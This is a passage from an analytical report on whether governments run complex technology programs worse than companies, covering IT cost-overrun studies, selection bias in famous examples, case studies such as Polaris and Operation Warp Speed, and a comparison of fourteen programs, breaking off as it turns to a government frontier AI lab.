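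Standish's sampling is also doubtful. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) reviews claims by other researchers that Standish collected too many failures and didn't explain its methods. Standish Group's *Chaos Manifesto* (2011) cites more than 80,000 completed projects and eight ways of gathering information, including surveys and interviews, but a sample that large would still be biased if failed projects were more likely to enter it.

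Standish's 1994 report put the average cost overrun at 189 percent. In *How large are software cost overruns?*, Jorgensen and Molokken-Ostvold (2006) compared this figure with other surveys. Their review of ten such surveys had found average overruns of about 33 percent. According to *Double Whammy*, part of the difference is that Standish averaged only the projects that overran. If six projects finish on budget and four go 50 percent over, this method gives an average overrun of 50 percent, while the average for all ten is 20 percent.

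Sources don't always agree on what the Standish surveys found. *Double Whammy* lists a 56 percent cost overrun and an 84 percent time overrun for 2004. Standish Group's *CHAOS Summary 2009* (2009) gives 84 percent as the cost overrun for that year, apparently because of a mix-up with the time overrun. *The Impact of IT Projects Complexity on Cost Overruns and Schedule Delays* (2022) gives 43 percent, which *Double Whammy* lists under 2002.

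Standish's headline figures combine companies and government agencies. Even if they were accurate, they would say nothing about which is worse.

### Public and private IT projects compared

Flyvbjerg and Budzier reported in 2011 that they found "little difference" between public and private projects. Their sample could hardly have revealed one, since at most about 120 of the 1,471 projects came from companies. The 2022 study allows a much better comparison:

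| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Projects compared | 1,748 | 2,759 |
| Median estimated cost | $0.4 million | $1.7 million |
| Median final cost as a multiple of the estimate | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Mean final cost as a multiple of the estimate | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The typical public project finished on budget, and the typical private project finished 10 percent under. The mean overrun was 110 percent for public projects and 40 percent for private ones, a much larger gap. This is the best statistical evidence that governments do worse, but the study did not match the projects by size or type.

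Single projects can also change the averages a lot. The $1,500 job that cost $425,000 was private, and it alone accounts for 16 of the 40 points in the private average. Companies look worse instead when the averages are in dollars, because their estimates averaged $4 million and their final costs averaged $12.5 million. But one private project that cost $8.7 billion accounts for $7.5 million of that $12.5 million, and the two averages cover different sets of projects.

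Companies differ from each other more than the public and private sectors do. *Double Whammy* describes one company whose 867 projects had a mean overrun of 286 percent, although its median project finished 38 percent under budget. At another company, the mean overrun was 16 percent. The same paper cites a survey in which chief financial officers said 35 percent of their finance IT projects came in on budget. The Pentagon reported the same share for its IT projects in fiscal 2020, though the officers and the Pentagon probably defined "on budget" differently.

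Research on transport suggests that government projects shouldn't all be grouped together, although roads and railways differ from software. *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (2013) found that costs rose by an average of 110 percent on projects owned by state enterprises, but by only 23 percent on those under ordinary public ownership, usually by a ministry. Private projects fell in between. The paper attributes the state enterprises' larger overruns to their avoiding both the public scrutiny that a ministry faces and the competition that a company faces.

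### How much of the gap is left

By the median estimate, public projects in the 2022 study were about four times as large as private ones. Size probably explains little of the gap in that sample, because extreme overruns followed much the same pattern among small, medium and large projects. But most of those projects were tiny compared with OCX or the NHS program. Size and complexity seem to matter more among very large programs, as RAND found with weapons.

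**Type and novelty.** The average final cost ranged from 1.3 times the estimate for enterprise resource planning (software that runs an organization's finances and operations) to 2.2 times for supply chain software. That range is wider than the gap between public and private projects. If agencies took on more of the risky types, this could explain much of the gap, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues didn't break down each type by sector or measure novelty.

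The type of project matters a great deal outside IT too. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* found that every Olympic Games had gone over budget and that nuclear power plants overran by an average of 120 percent. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) used a newer database of 11,011 projects of 23 types and found that about half of them (5,596) went over budget.

Federal agencies had to answer the researchers' requests for data, but only 29 of the 367 companies the researchers approached agreed to take part. Companies that keep good records and don't mind sharing them probably run better projects than the rest, so the true private average is likely worse than 40 percent.

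Public failures are also easier to find. GAO reviews the Pentagon's business software every year, and its *DOD Efforts to Buy and Maintain IT Systems Are Billions Over Budget* (2025) reports that 12 of 24 systems had become more expensive since January 2023, while 10 were on time and on budget. The largest increase was $815.5 million, for a system that tracks maintenance and repairs, and officials attributed it to added capabilities. A company that spent more to add capabilities to its own software would rarely have to disclose it.

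The 2022 study also left out canceled projects, so Trailblazer and the Virtual Case File wouldn't have counted against the government. Leaving them out could hide an advantage for companies if they abandon bad projects sooner, before spending much. But it could also make companies look better than they are, by removing their worst failures from the average.

Nobody can reliably subtract these effects from the 70-point gap. A fair comparison would probably shrink the gap in the means considerably, and the data are consistent with either a moderate government disadvantage or none. They don't support the Belfer Center paper's claim that government technology projects "fail by default," at least on cost, since the typical public project finished on budget. A better test would match public and private projects by size and type, include the canceled ones, and check whether anyone used the results.

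## How the choice of examples distorts the record

Most people who argue about government technology rely on famous examples rather than large data sets. Supporters of a government AI lab bring up Apollo and GPS, and opponents bring up HealthCare.gov. The examples are accurate, but people have heard of these programs partly because of how they turned out.

### One history, two memories

Suppose a government runs 100 technology programs and 20 succeed. An admirer has heard of half the successes and one in 20 of the failures. For a critic, those proportions are reversed.

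| | Successes | Failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| What the admirer remembers | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| What the critic remembers | 1 | 40 | 2% |

Both of them have their facts right. More examples wouldn't help, because with 1,000 programs the admirer would know of 100 successes and 40 failures, and would only become more confident in the 71 percent success rate.

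If the true ratio of successes to failures is 1 to 4, an admirer of government programs who is ten times as likely to hear of a success as of a failure will hear of them in a ratio of 10 to 4. A critic who is ten times as likely to hear of a failure will hear of them in a ratio of 1 to 40. Readers could correct for this distortion if they knew how much more likely one kind of story was to spread, but nobody has measured this.

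Comparisons with companies can be even more misleading. If companies and the government each succeed 20 times in 100, but the public remembers companies as the admirer does and the government as the critic does, companies will seem to succeed about 30 times as often.

### Failures that companies can hide

Government auditors such as GAO publish what they find when an agency's project fails. A company's auditors report to the company, which must disclose a failed project only if it sells shares or bonds to the public and the loss is large enough to matter to investors.

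In 2004 Ford abandoned Everest, a new purchasing system, and went back to its old software. Press reports put the cost as high as $400 million, which is more than twice the cost of the FBI's Virtual Case File but only about 0.2 percent of Ford's revenue that year. The supermarket chain Lidl, which has no public shareholders, stopped work on a new inventory system in 2018 after seven years and, according to the German press, about €500 million. Specialists know both cases, but no legislature held hearings about them.

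People forget failed commercial products too. *Technology Policy and Economic Growth* (Borrus and Stowsky, 1997) cites Apple's Lisa computer, which failed before the Macintosh succeeded, and General Electric's and Westinghouse's failed investments in mainframe computers. It argues that private failures leave the market quietly, while public failures draw accusations of wasting taxpayers' money. Borrus and Stowsky favored government support for technology, but their point about publicity seems right.

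Mazzucato (2015), in *The creative state*, complains of public outcry when government fails "and silence when it succeeds." She compares the roughly $500 million loan that the US government guaranteed for Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011, with the $465 million it lent to Tesla. Solyndra became a scandal, while few people connect Tesla with the government.

Two loans are still a selected sample, and counting all the loans would be a better test. By late 2014 the Energy Department had lost about $780 million, or roughly 2 percent of $34 billion, on the loan programs that financed both companies. Solyndra therefore looks like an exception, but many of the other loans went to solar and wind farms that already had customers for their electricity, and those loans were much safer than backing a new kind of panel.

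"Silence" is also too strong for government successes in general. NASA has never been shy about Apollo.

### Secret, canceled and redefined programs

Secrecy can hide both successes and failures. By 1973, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments. The agency kept this secret until 1997, so American academics who invented it independently got the credit. In 2005, the United States canceled a large part of Boeing's contract for new spy satellites after spending billions of dollars, and the public learned most of the details from a newspaper two years later. Even when a secret failure becomes known, officials may withhold the evidence, as they did with the audit of Trailblazer. Outsiders can't tell whether the programs that are still secret are better or worse than the known ones.

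Canceled programs are easy to forget, particularly small ones. Suppose an agency pays for ten prototypes, drops nine early and turns the tenth into something useful. All ten may have been sensible bets, but a historian who describes only the tenth will make the agency look brilliant at picking winners, and a critic who lists the other nine will make it look incompetent.

Governments sometimes cancel successful programs, so a researcher who counts every cancellation as a failure will misjudge some of them. *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era* (Noll, 2003) says the US government ended two successful 1970s programs, on broadcast satellites and solar cells, because the new technologies had begun to hurt some companies.

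People also change a program's goals after they know the result. Defenders of DARPA's Strategic Computing program, which never produced the machine intelligence it had promised, point to its help with military transport. An Evonomics article similarly defends Concorde, the supersonic airliner, on the grounds that nobody has added up all the benefits of the investment. Side benefits are real and worth counting, but one has to count them for every program and subtract what the same engineers would have produced elsewhere. Otherwise nearly any large program will count as a success, since thousands of engineers are bound to learn something useful.

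These habits affect what agencies fund as well as what people remember. The Cato Institute says that a program's supporters may avoid risky projects because opponents will cite each failure as proof that the whole program has failed. Noll adds that Congress often asks agencies for examples of commercial success, which encourages them to back projects that companies would have paid for anyway. He cites a study of a federal grant program for small businesses, which found that firms seemed to cut their own research spending by about as much as they received. An agency running such a program could show Congress a long list of successful products that firms would have developed without the grants.

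### Did the state drive major innovations?

The economist Mariana Mazzucato is the best-known defender of the government's record. She argues that governments do much more than pay for basic science, and that American agencies chose and financed whole new fields long before private investors would. Her favorite example is the iPhone, because public money helped develop the internet, GPS, touchscreens and the speech recognition behind Siri. The Breakthrough Institute's *Case Studies in American Innovation* (2010) had made a similar argument, adding that military and space programs bought nearly all the early microchips and helped cut their price by a factor of 50.

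Mazzucato's critics object first to her method. In *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* (2015), Alberto Mingardi, who runs a free-market think tank in Milan, calls her evidence "shaky." He notes that government spending grew from about 10 percent of GDP to more than 40 percent in most Western democracies during the twentieth century, so some of it was sure to be connected to any important invention. Critics writing for AIER, another free-market institute, joke that by her reasoning the city of Mountain View caused Google's search engine by building the road outside its office.

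Someone who starts with the iPhone and works backward will find the public money that contributed to it but miss the public money that produced nothing useful. This method can show that the government contributed to a success, but not how often government investments succeed or whether a company would have done the same work a few years later.

Mingardi also says that Mazzucato treats lucky side effects as if officials had planned them. The Pentagon paid for the internet's forerunner for its own purposes, and he doubts that anyone there foresaw the commercial internet. One inventor of the iPhone's touch technology had a National Science Foundation scholarship as a doctoral student, but so did about 2,000 other people a year. The economist Arthur Diamond goes further in the IMF's *Taking on the critics* (2020), arguing that officials can't innovate well because they are neither immersed in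 the problem nor free to follow hunches.

Mazzucato replies in the same article that the government spent billions of dollars on GPS long before Uber could use it. This is a good answer to Diamond, since GPS was new, difficult and useful, but a weaker one to Mingardi, because the Pentagon wanted navigation for its forces and wasn't trying to help companies like Uber.

How much intention matters depends on the question. A taxpayer deciding whether public research is worth the money should count lucky results too. A government that wants a particular product by a particular date can't rely on luck, so only planned results are good evidence that it will get one.

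The iPhone example also combines several different government roles. The Pentagon specified, funded and ran GPS. It was also an early customer for microchips, which two private companies had invented. For the touchscreen, a public agency paid part of a student's costs. Only the Pentagon's role in GPS is much like running a laboratory that has to deliver something.

Mazzucato's discussion of AI in *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it* (2026) has the same problem. She credits the state with catalyzing the AI revolution, partly because DARPA paid universities and a research institute to work on speech recognition in the 1970s. DARPA did pay for important early work, but giving grants to universities requires different skills from training a frontier model. When a paper calling for public AI cited Mazzucato's history in support, Lockwood similarly objected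 that the argument was too broad because it ignored the differences between AI and other technologies that began with government help.

Mazzucato's treatment of failures is less convincing. Mingardi quotes her as saying that when the state failed, as with Concorde, it was often attempting something much harder than most businesses do. That may be true, and harder projects should fail more often. But unless someone rates the difficulty in advance, this argument can excuse any failure, while the successes still count in full.

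Her critics are selective too. Mingardi credits the internet router to Cisco, a private company. But Cisco's founders came from Stanford, and its early routers used software that Stanford staff had written, partly with DARPA money.

### Cohen and Noll's six programs

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) is more systematic. It examines six American programs in detail: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the Clinch River breeder reactor, synthetic fuels from coal, and solar cells.

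Linda Cohen told Michaud, in the interview *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that only the satellites, out of six programs, had repaid their cost. She considered solar cells a technical success and the other four programs failures. Her complaint about those four was that officials carried on after learning that the technology probably wouldn't work commercially. She didn't object to the losses themselves, since research often loses money.

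Clinch River, a breeder reactor project, is her clearest case. A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, which seemed valuable in the 1960s, when electricity use was growing fast, uranium looked scarce and the nuclear industry was booming. By 1975 none of those conditions held, yet the government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years. The project gave work to contractors all over the country, so many members of Congress had a reason to keep it going. As its cost rose, officials cut the smaller research projects that might have been useful later.

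This is a fairer test than asking whether a program made money, because it judges officials by what they knew at the time. The conclusion, quoted in *Publicly funded demonstrations* (Nemet 2023), was that political biases make government projects "susceptible to performance underruns and cost overruns."

Cohen and Noll chose programs meant to produce technology for commercial use, which suited their question but left out ordinary weapons and basic research. All six programs came from aerospace or energy, so they were not a random sample even of commercial programs. The National Academies' *Government Support for Civilian Technology* describes federal successes in agriculture, medicine and computing. For instance, government or military users supported every major American computer project between 1945 and 1955. Six programs from those fields might have led Cohen and Noll to a much more favorable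 conclusion, although the National Academies also picked its examples.

Six programs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if Cohen and Noll had drawn them at random, two successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent. Their work is therefore much better evidence of how politics keeps a bad program alive than of how often this happens.

A later, larger study, Hart's *Across the "Second Valley of Death"* (2017), examined 53 energy demonstration projects that the Energy Department began between 2009 and 2011. He found that the department performed somewhat better than Cohen and Noll's book would suggest, especially at ending weak projects. But the money for these projects came from a single stimulus law with a fixed end date, and Hart warns that the conditions that made cancellation easier may not last.

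### How often the government was in control

Another approach is to list important inventions and ask who controlled each. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled an unpublished list of technologies invented between 1880 and 2023, including the automobile, the digital computer and the laser. A later analysis used a slightly altered version of the list to help forecast whether the US government would control the first artificial general intelligence. It defined control as being able to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the first success. Joint projects with companies could count as control, but regulating a company did not.

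| Technologies | Total | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| From the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| From other years | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| High cost | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Low to medium cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The totals include fractions because several groups shared some inventions, such as the computer. "High cost" means at least $1 billion in today's terms, adjusted for the size of the economy.

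These figures are rough. If one of the eight expensive technologies changed category, the 38 percent would become 25 or 50 percent. The list omits the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the F-35, and it mixes broad fields such as nanotechnology with single laboratory results. Much of the classification also depends on judgment. The list puts the first synthetic virus, from 2002, under government control, although university scientists made it with Pentagon money.

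Even a perfect list of this kind would show how often the government controlled important inventions but not how competent it was at producing them, because the list includes only technologies that somebody invented. Suppose the government controlled 28 of 100 important inventions. The list would look the same whether the government had tried 40 times and succeeded 70 percent of the time or tried 560 times and succeeded 5 percent of the time.

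The higher share in wartime probably has a similar explanation. Governments attempt more in a war, which could explain the difference even if their officials become no more capable. The figures may help predict whether Washington will take charge of advanced AI, but they are almost no help in predicting how well it would manage the work.

### What an unbiased sample would need

To find a true success rate, researchers would have to choose the programs before looking at how they ended. They could list every technology program above a certain size in the federal budgets of certain years, along with the goals officials stated at the time. They would then follow every program, including canceled ones, for the same number of years and judge it against those goals. Auditors with security clearances could do this for classified programs and publish only the totals.

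*The Valley of Death, the Technology Pork Barrel, and Public Support* (Zipperer, Nemet and Kraus, 2017) provides data on 511 demonstration projects in nine areas of low-carbon technology, with written rules for choosing the cases. Other researchers can therefore check whether the rules favored successes or failures, which they can't do with a list of famous examples.

Researchers would find it harder to get the same information about private programs. They would need to include programs that executives would prefer not to discuss, and few companies agreed to take part even in the largest study of IT projects.

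The sample would also have to be large. If governments succeeded 20 percent of the time and companies 30 percent, researchers would need about 290 programs from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could easily find that many software upgrades but not that many programs like Apollo, so a sample big enough to give a reliable rate would consist mostly of projects that have little in common with a frontier AI lab.

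## Organizational conditions that separate success from failure

Nobody has the large, unbiased sample that would show how often governments succeed, so people who study technology programs mostly compare the ones they know and look for what the successes had in common. They keep coming back to seven conditions. Each can fit almost any story unless someone states what would count as meeting it:

1. In-house capability: the government's own engineers can judge the design, and they have the authority to overrule the contractor.
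2. One accountable leader: a single person settles questions of cost, schedule and design, and stays long enough to answer for the result.
3. A stable goal with a clear test: the purpose stays the same, and supporters and opponents would agree on whether the program had achieved it.
4. Mature technology at the start: a prototype of each critical part has worked in realistic conditions before full development begins.
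5. Early delivery: the intended users rely on a first version while engineers are still developing the rest.
6. More than one supplier or approach: if one fails, another can take its place.
7. Power to cancel: somebody can stop the program, or a failing part of it, before most of the money is gone.

### Polaris and its planning method

People can easily credit a success to the wrong cause. In 1955 the US Navy created a Special Projects Office under Admiral William Raborn to develop a ballistic missile that a submerged submarine could launch. According to *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List* (Pryce, 2011), the office had the missile, Polaris, in service by 1960. Many people had thought the job impossible, and the office became famous for how it planned the work.

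Its method was the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT. For each task, managers estimated the shortest time it might take (*a*), the most likely time (*m*) and the longest (*b*). A computer calculated the expected time as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, so a task with estimates of 4, 6 and 14 weeks was expected to take 7 weeks. The computer then added up the expected times along every path through the project. The longest path set the delivery date, so managers knew which delays mattered most.

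Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, found that PERT protected the program from outside interference at least as much as it helped manage it. Elsewhere he writes that PERT "had nothing directly to do with the technical success" of Polaris. Its charts and printouts persuaded officials that the office was exceptionally well run, so they gave it money and left it alone. Sapolsky writes that it "mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed," as long as the right people believed that they did (quoted in Laufer, 2014).

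Agencies and companies around the world then copied PERT. The FBI later put similar faith in procedure. Lerner quotes the bureau's chief information officer listing the management processes that were supposed to keep Sentinel on track, but the contractor then delivered software that deleted hours of users' work.

Laufer also quotes the management scholars Andrew Davies and Michael Hobday, who credit Polaris's success to inspired leadership, good management and shared commitment. These explanations are hardly better than PERT, because people tend to call leadership inspired after it has worked. The Navy's early delivery of the missile is more informative, because anyone could have observed it at the time. The Navy accepted a first version with a range of about 1,200 nautical miles, less than it wanted, and fielded longer-range versions in 1962 and 1964.

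### Operation Warp Speed

On May 15, 2020, four months after scientists published the genetic code of the COVID-19 virus, the US government announced a joint effort by its health and defense departments to produce a vaccine. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken more than four years to develop (Hall and Packard, *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group*, 2022). Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, led the science, and General Gustave Perna ran operations. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021 (GAO, *Operation Warp Speed*, 2021).

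Companies normally develop a vaccine one stage at a time. They test it on animals, then on gradually larger groups of people, and leave most of the manufacturing until late, because each stage is expensive and many vaccines fail. Warp Speed kept the human trials but overlapped the stages, which Perna (2021) described to the Senate as "parallel execution." The government paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and would lose the money spent on any that failed. The final trials still had more than 30,000 volunteers each.

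Officials backed six vaccines of three types. Moderna and Pfizer used messenger RNA, a molecule that instructs a person's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. Janssen and AstraZeneca used an altered cold virus to deliver similar instructions. Sanofi and Novavax injected the viral protein itself. If each type had an independent 50 percent chance of working, backing all three would have given about an 88 percent chance that at least one worked.

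Each company's first production contract was for 100 million doses. The amounts and terms come from GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), and the later status from GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022):

| Company | First production contract | When the government paid | US authorization by January 2022 |
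|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | On delivery, after authorization | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion, August 2020 | At milestones | December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen | $1 billion, August 2020 | At milestones | February 27, 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | At milestones | None |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | At milestones | None |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion, October 2020 | At milestones | None |

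The last three contracts were worth $4.6 billion, more than half of the total. Nobody knew in mid-2020 which three vaccines would succeed, which is a reason not to call the money wasted. Only the protein method had previously produced a licensed vaccine, according to GAO. If officials had insisted on proven technology, they would have chosen Novavax and Sanofi and had no authorized vaccine by January 2022.

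*Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* likens the vaccine contracts to advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product that doesn't exist yet. Pfizer's came closest, because the company paid for its own research and would receive $19.50 a dose if the vaccine worked and nothing if it failed. Moderna's price was $12.25 a dose, plus a $3 bonus if the vaccine was authorized by the end of January 2021. But the government had also given Moderna $430 million for development in April 2020. Spread over the first 100 million doses, that money raises Moderna's price, including the bonus, to about $19.55 a dose, slightly more than Pfizer's.

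Pfizer did not agree to two terms that the other five companies accepted. In return for sharing the risk, the government could put its own people in those companies' factories. If the companies abandoned their vaccines, another manufacturer could use their formulas to supply the government.

Warp Speed moved quickly partly because senior officials attended working meetings and approved contracts promptly. GAO was told that this saved months. The government also used a defense law to give vaccine makers priority for scarce supplies. But two companies complained that they had to report the same information to several offices and couldn't tell who made the decisions. The Pentagon office that handled much of the contracting had only 10 to 12 people working directly with the project teams. It got permission to add about 75 more around May 2021, after the main contracts were signed.

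The first authorization came less than seven months after the launch, for a vaccine that was about 95 percent effective in trials. Production was slower. Slaoui had predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020. A manufacturing consultant told Michigan Public that this was "a fantasy," and companies had released 63.7 million doses by January 31, 2021. By September 2021, the government had acquired more than 673 million doses, enough to vaccinate 373 million people, and its vaccine commitments had grown from about $13 billion at the end of 2020 to at least $29.8 billion.

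Hall and Packard, who took part in Warp Speed, cite an estimate that its vaccines and treatments had prevented 1.1 million American deaths by November 2021. Treatment contracts added more than $10 billion to the program's cost, bringing it to roughly $36,000 per death prevented. Pfizer would probably have produced a vaccine anyway, so this calculation gives the program too much credit. But even if Warp Speed prevented only a tenth of those deaths, it cost about $360,000 per death prevented. US agencies often consider a safety rule worthwhile at around $10 million per life saved.

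The seven months also exclude years of earlier research. In 2013, DARPA gave Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million to develop its messenger RNA technology. Hall and Packard caution that money was no constraint on the program and that some of its methods may not work outside an emergency. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticizes the program for being temporary, reactive and specific to COVID-19. Once the first vaccines existed, officials turned to buying and distributing them and neglected future needs. The government dismantled much of what it had built once it reached its goal, as it did with Apollo.

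### Fourteen programs compared

A question mark after an entry below means people could reasonably disagree with it. A question mark alone means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Program | Result | In-house capability | One leader | Stable goal, clear test | Mature technology | Early delivery | Several suppliers or approaches | Power to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Success | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | ? |
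| Polaris | Success | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes? | ? |
| Apollo | Success | Yes | Yes? | Yes | No | No | No | ? |
| GPS (original) | Success | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentinel (in-house) | Success | Yes | ? | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Commercial Crew | Success | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes? | Partly | Yes | Yes? |
| Warp Speed | Success | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
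| F-35 | Mixed | ? | ? | Yes? | No | Partly | No | No? |
| Space Launch System | Mixed | Yes | ? | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fifth Generation | Failure | Yes | Yes? | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Trailblazer | Failure | Partly | No | No | No? | No | No | Partly |
| Future Combat Systems | Failure | No | ? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| NHS detailed records | Failure | No | Yes | No? | Partly | No | Partly | No |
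| OCX | Failure | No? | No? | Partly | ? | Partly | Partly | No |

In-house capability and a clear goal best separate the successes from the failures. All seven successes had capable government engineers, though two of those entries are doubtful. Only one of the five failures did. Six successes had a stable goal with a clear test, and none of the failures did. But neither condition is enough for success. Japan's Fifth Generation institute had excellent engineers and met its speed target, but hardly anyone wanted its machines. The NSA also had plenty of talent, but the people who best understood Trailblazer's problem had no authority over it.

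A single leader matters less than people often suppose. BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed’s successes, limitations and lessons* (2021) calls Slaoui the "co-leader" of Warp Speed, and Project Maven kept gaining users while the Pentagon moved it from office to office. A strong leader also speeds up bad decisions as well as good ones. Richard Granger used his unusual authority over the NHS program to sign contracts before officials knew what hospitals needed.

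Mature technology looks even less essential. The Space Launch System reused parts that had flown for decades and was still about six years late, while the Manhattan Project, Polaris and Apollo all began with technology that didn't work yet. In *Lost Roots*, Lenfle and Loch argue that the projects that founded modern project management attempted what was not yet possible, and succeeded partly by trying several solutions in parallel. The Manhattan Project pursued two plutonium routes and three uranium routes, according to Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020). It also quotes Lenfle and Loch as writing that experienced project managers "react with distaste" when they hear this.

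A better rule is that a program needs either mature technology or enough money to pursue several approaches. Warp Speed and the Manhattan Project had the money and pursued several approaches. Future Combat Systems and the Fifth Generation project had neither mature technology nor enough money for that. Apollo is an exception, because NASA built only one design for the lunar lander and one for the big rocket, though it spent heavily on ground tests.

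Having several suppliers helps only if one can replace another. The NHS program hired four but gave each its own region, so hospitals couldn't choose between them. When Accenture left, another struggling supplier took over its work.

A program can plan to deliver early and still fail to do so. The Trailblazer plan described by the Department of Defense Inspector General included "spiral developments," but analysts would have had to wait nine years for the first one. OCX's programmers also worked iteratively, but nobody used most of the early versions to fly satellites. Some programs, such as a Moon landing, can't deliver early because a partial result is of no use.

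Unlike the other conditions, the power to cancel improves results across many programs rather than within a single one, because money from a bad program can pay for something better. Defense Secretary Robert Gates saved a lot of money by canceling Future Combat Systems, but that didn't make the program a success.

### The DARPA model

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, relies on this power more than most agencies do. It has no laboratories of its own. Its program managers, who number about 100 and often come from universities or companies, typically serve for three to five years. Each designs a program, chooses the researchers, and moves or withdraws money as results come in. Several teams often work on the same problem, and the short terms give managers little time to become attached to a failing idea.

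Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs and two other innovation researchers argue that this model suits young technologies with a lot of room to improve. DARPA's successes, including the forerunner of the internet, don't show how often the model fails, so a better test is ARPA-E, which Congress created to do similar work on energy. The energy researcher Anna Goldstein and her colleagues compared start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with other clean-energy start-ups. The funded companies went on to patent about twice as much, but they weren't clearly more likely to survive or attract investment than companies ARPA-E had rejected.

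This suggests the model is better at producing inventions than at getting people to use them. DARPA's grant to Moderna was less than 0.1% of what Warp Speed later committed to vaccines. Testing and making the vaccine required far more money and a different kind of organization. The model also doesn't prevent big mistakes. DARPA helped start Future Combat Systems, and its Strategic Computing program made three applications depend on expert systems.

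### What GAO's leading companies do

GAO has studied how leading companies develop new products, and recommends that the Pentagon copy them. Every six months, the companies review what users need, what the product will include, what it is worth to the company, and when it should be ready. If a review goes badly, they redirect, pause or stop the work. Managers of a group of products can add resources to a weak one, or discontinue an outdated one that is hurting demand for its replacement.

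Engineering teams model the design, test physical and digital prototypes, and prepare the factory in overlapping stages. Once a design meets users' minimum needs, they stop changing its hardware and add functions later through software. Designers, testers, manufacturers and users contribute to one shared set of data, so a problem a user finds can quickly reach the engineers.

GAO says the Pentagon tends to "fail slow." Since 2015 the Navy has spent about $3.7 billion modernizing seven old cruisers. It spent $1.84 billion on four that it retired before they could deploy again, and none of the other three will gain the five extra years of service the Navy wanted. A review every six months might have stopped some of this work much earlier. A 2025 law gives the Pentagon's new portfolio executives the power to end a weapon's development.

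GAO's advice is sensible, but GAO chose companies that were already successful, and unsuccessful companies may hold the same six-monthly reviews. Companies also learn from falling sales that a product is failing, while an agency building its own fighter or control system doesn't get that signal. A contractor with factories in many congressional districts can also defend a bad program in ways that a product team inside a company can't.

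### Are these conditions only hindsight?

People filling in a table like the one above already know how each program ended and tend to see clear goals and strong engineers in the ones that succeeded. They can also adjust the conditions to fit the outcomes. The rule that a program needs either mature technology or several approaches fits these cases better than either condition alone, partly because it was written after comparing the cases. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, so 14 programs can't show how much each condition matters. The list also leaves out money and urgency, which the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Warp Speed all had.

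Some of the evidence predates the results. GAO warned in 2007 that the Army was too close to its contractors on Future Combat Systems. The NHS program's senior clinical adviser wrote in 2004 that it might have bought the wrong product. Warp Speed's leaders published their reasons for backing several types of vaccine in August 2020, before results from any of the final trials were available.

But successful programs get warnings too. In 1965 Samuel Phillips had no confidence in Apollo's main spacecraft contractor, and many people doubted that Warp Speed could deliver a vaccine in 2020. A fair test would count these false alarms. Independent experts could score new programs on the seven conditions at approval, seal the scores, and compare them with the results ten years later.

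They could score some conditions much more easily than others, and a government can't create all of them simply by deciding to:

| Condition | Can outsiders check it at the start? | Can a government create it by decision? |
|---|---|---|
| In-house capability | Mostly | It can grant authority at once, but building skill takes years |
| One leader | Yes, but not whether the leader will stay | Yes |
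| Stable goal, clear test | The test, but not the stability | It can write the test, but outside events may change the goal |
| Mature technology | Yes, from prototype tests | Only by waiting or asking for less |
| Early delivery | Only the plan | Yes, if part of the system is useful by itself |
| Several suppliers or approaches | Yes | Usually, if it will pay more and capable suppliers exist |
| Power to cancel | The legal power, but not the willingness to use it | It can change laws and contracts, but not remove political pressure |

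In-house capability is the hardest of these to create quickly. Warp Speed could start fast because it borrowed vaccine scientists whom the health department already employed and Army staff who already knew how to write unusual contracts. When the partnership dissolved at the end of 2021, the health department had identified the skills it would need to carry on alone, but GAO found it had no strategy for getting them.

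## What the record predicts for a government frontier AI lab

Operation Warp Speed had government vaccine scientists to borrow, but a government that set up a frontier AI lab today would have few people on its staff who had ever trained a frontier model. Pessimists think that this and other familiar weaknesses would sink the lab. Their argument has four premises:

1. Governments do worse at complex, fast-moving technology programs than whoever would otherwise do the work.
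2. A frontier AI lab is such a program.
3. The usual causes of failure would be present in it.
4. Making the lab a top national priority would not remove them.

### Testing the premises

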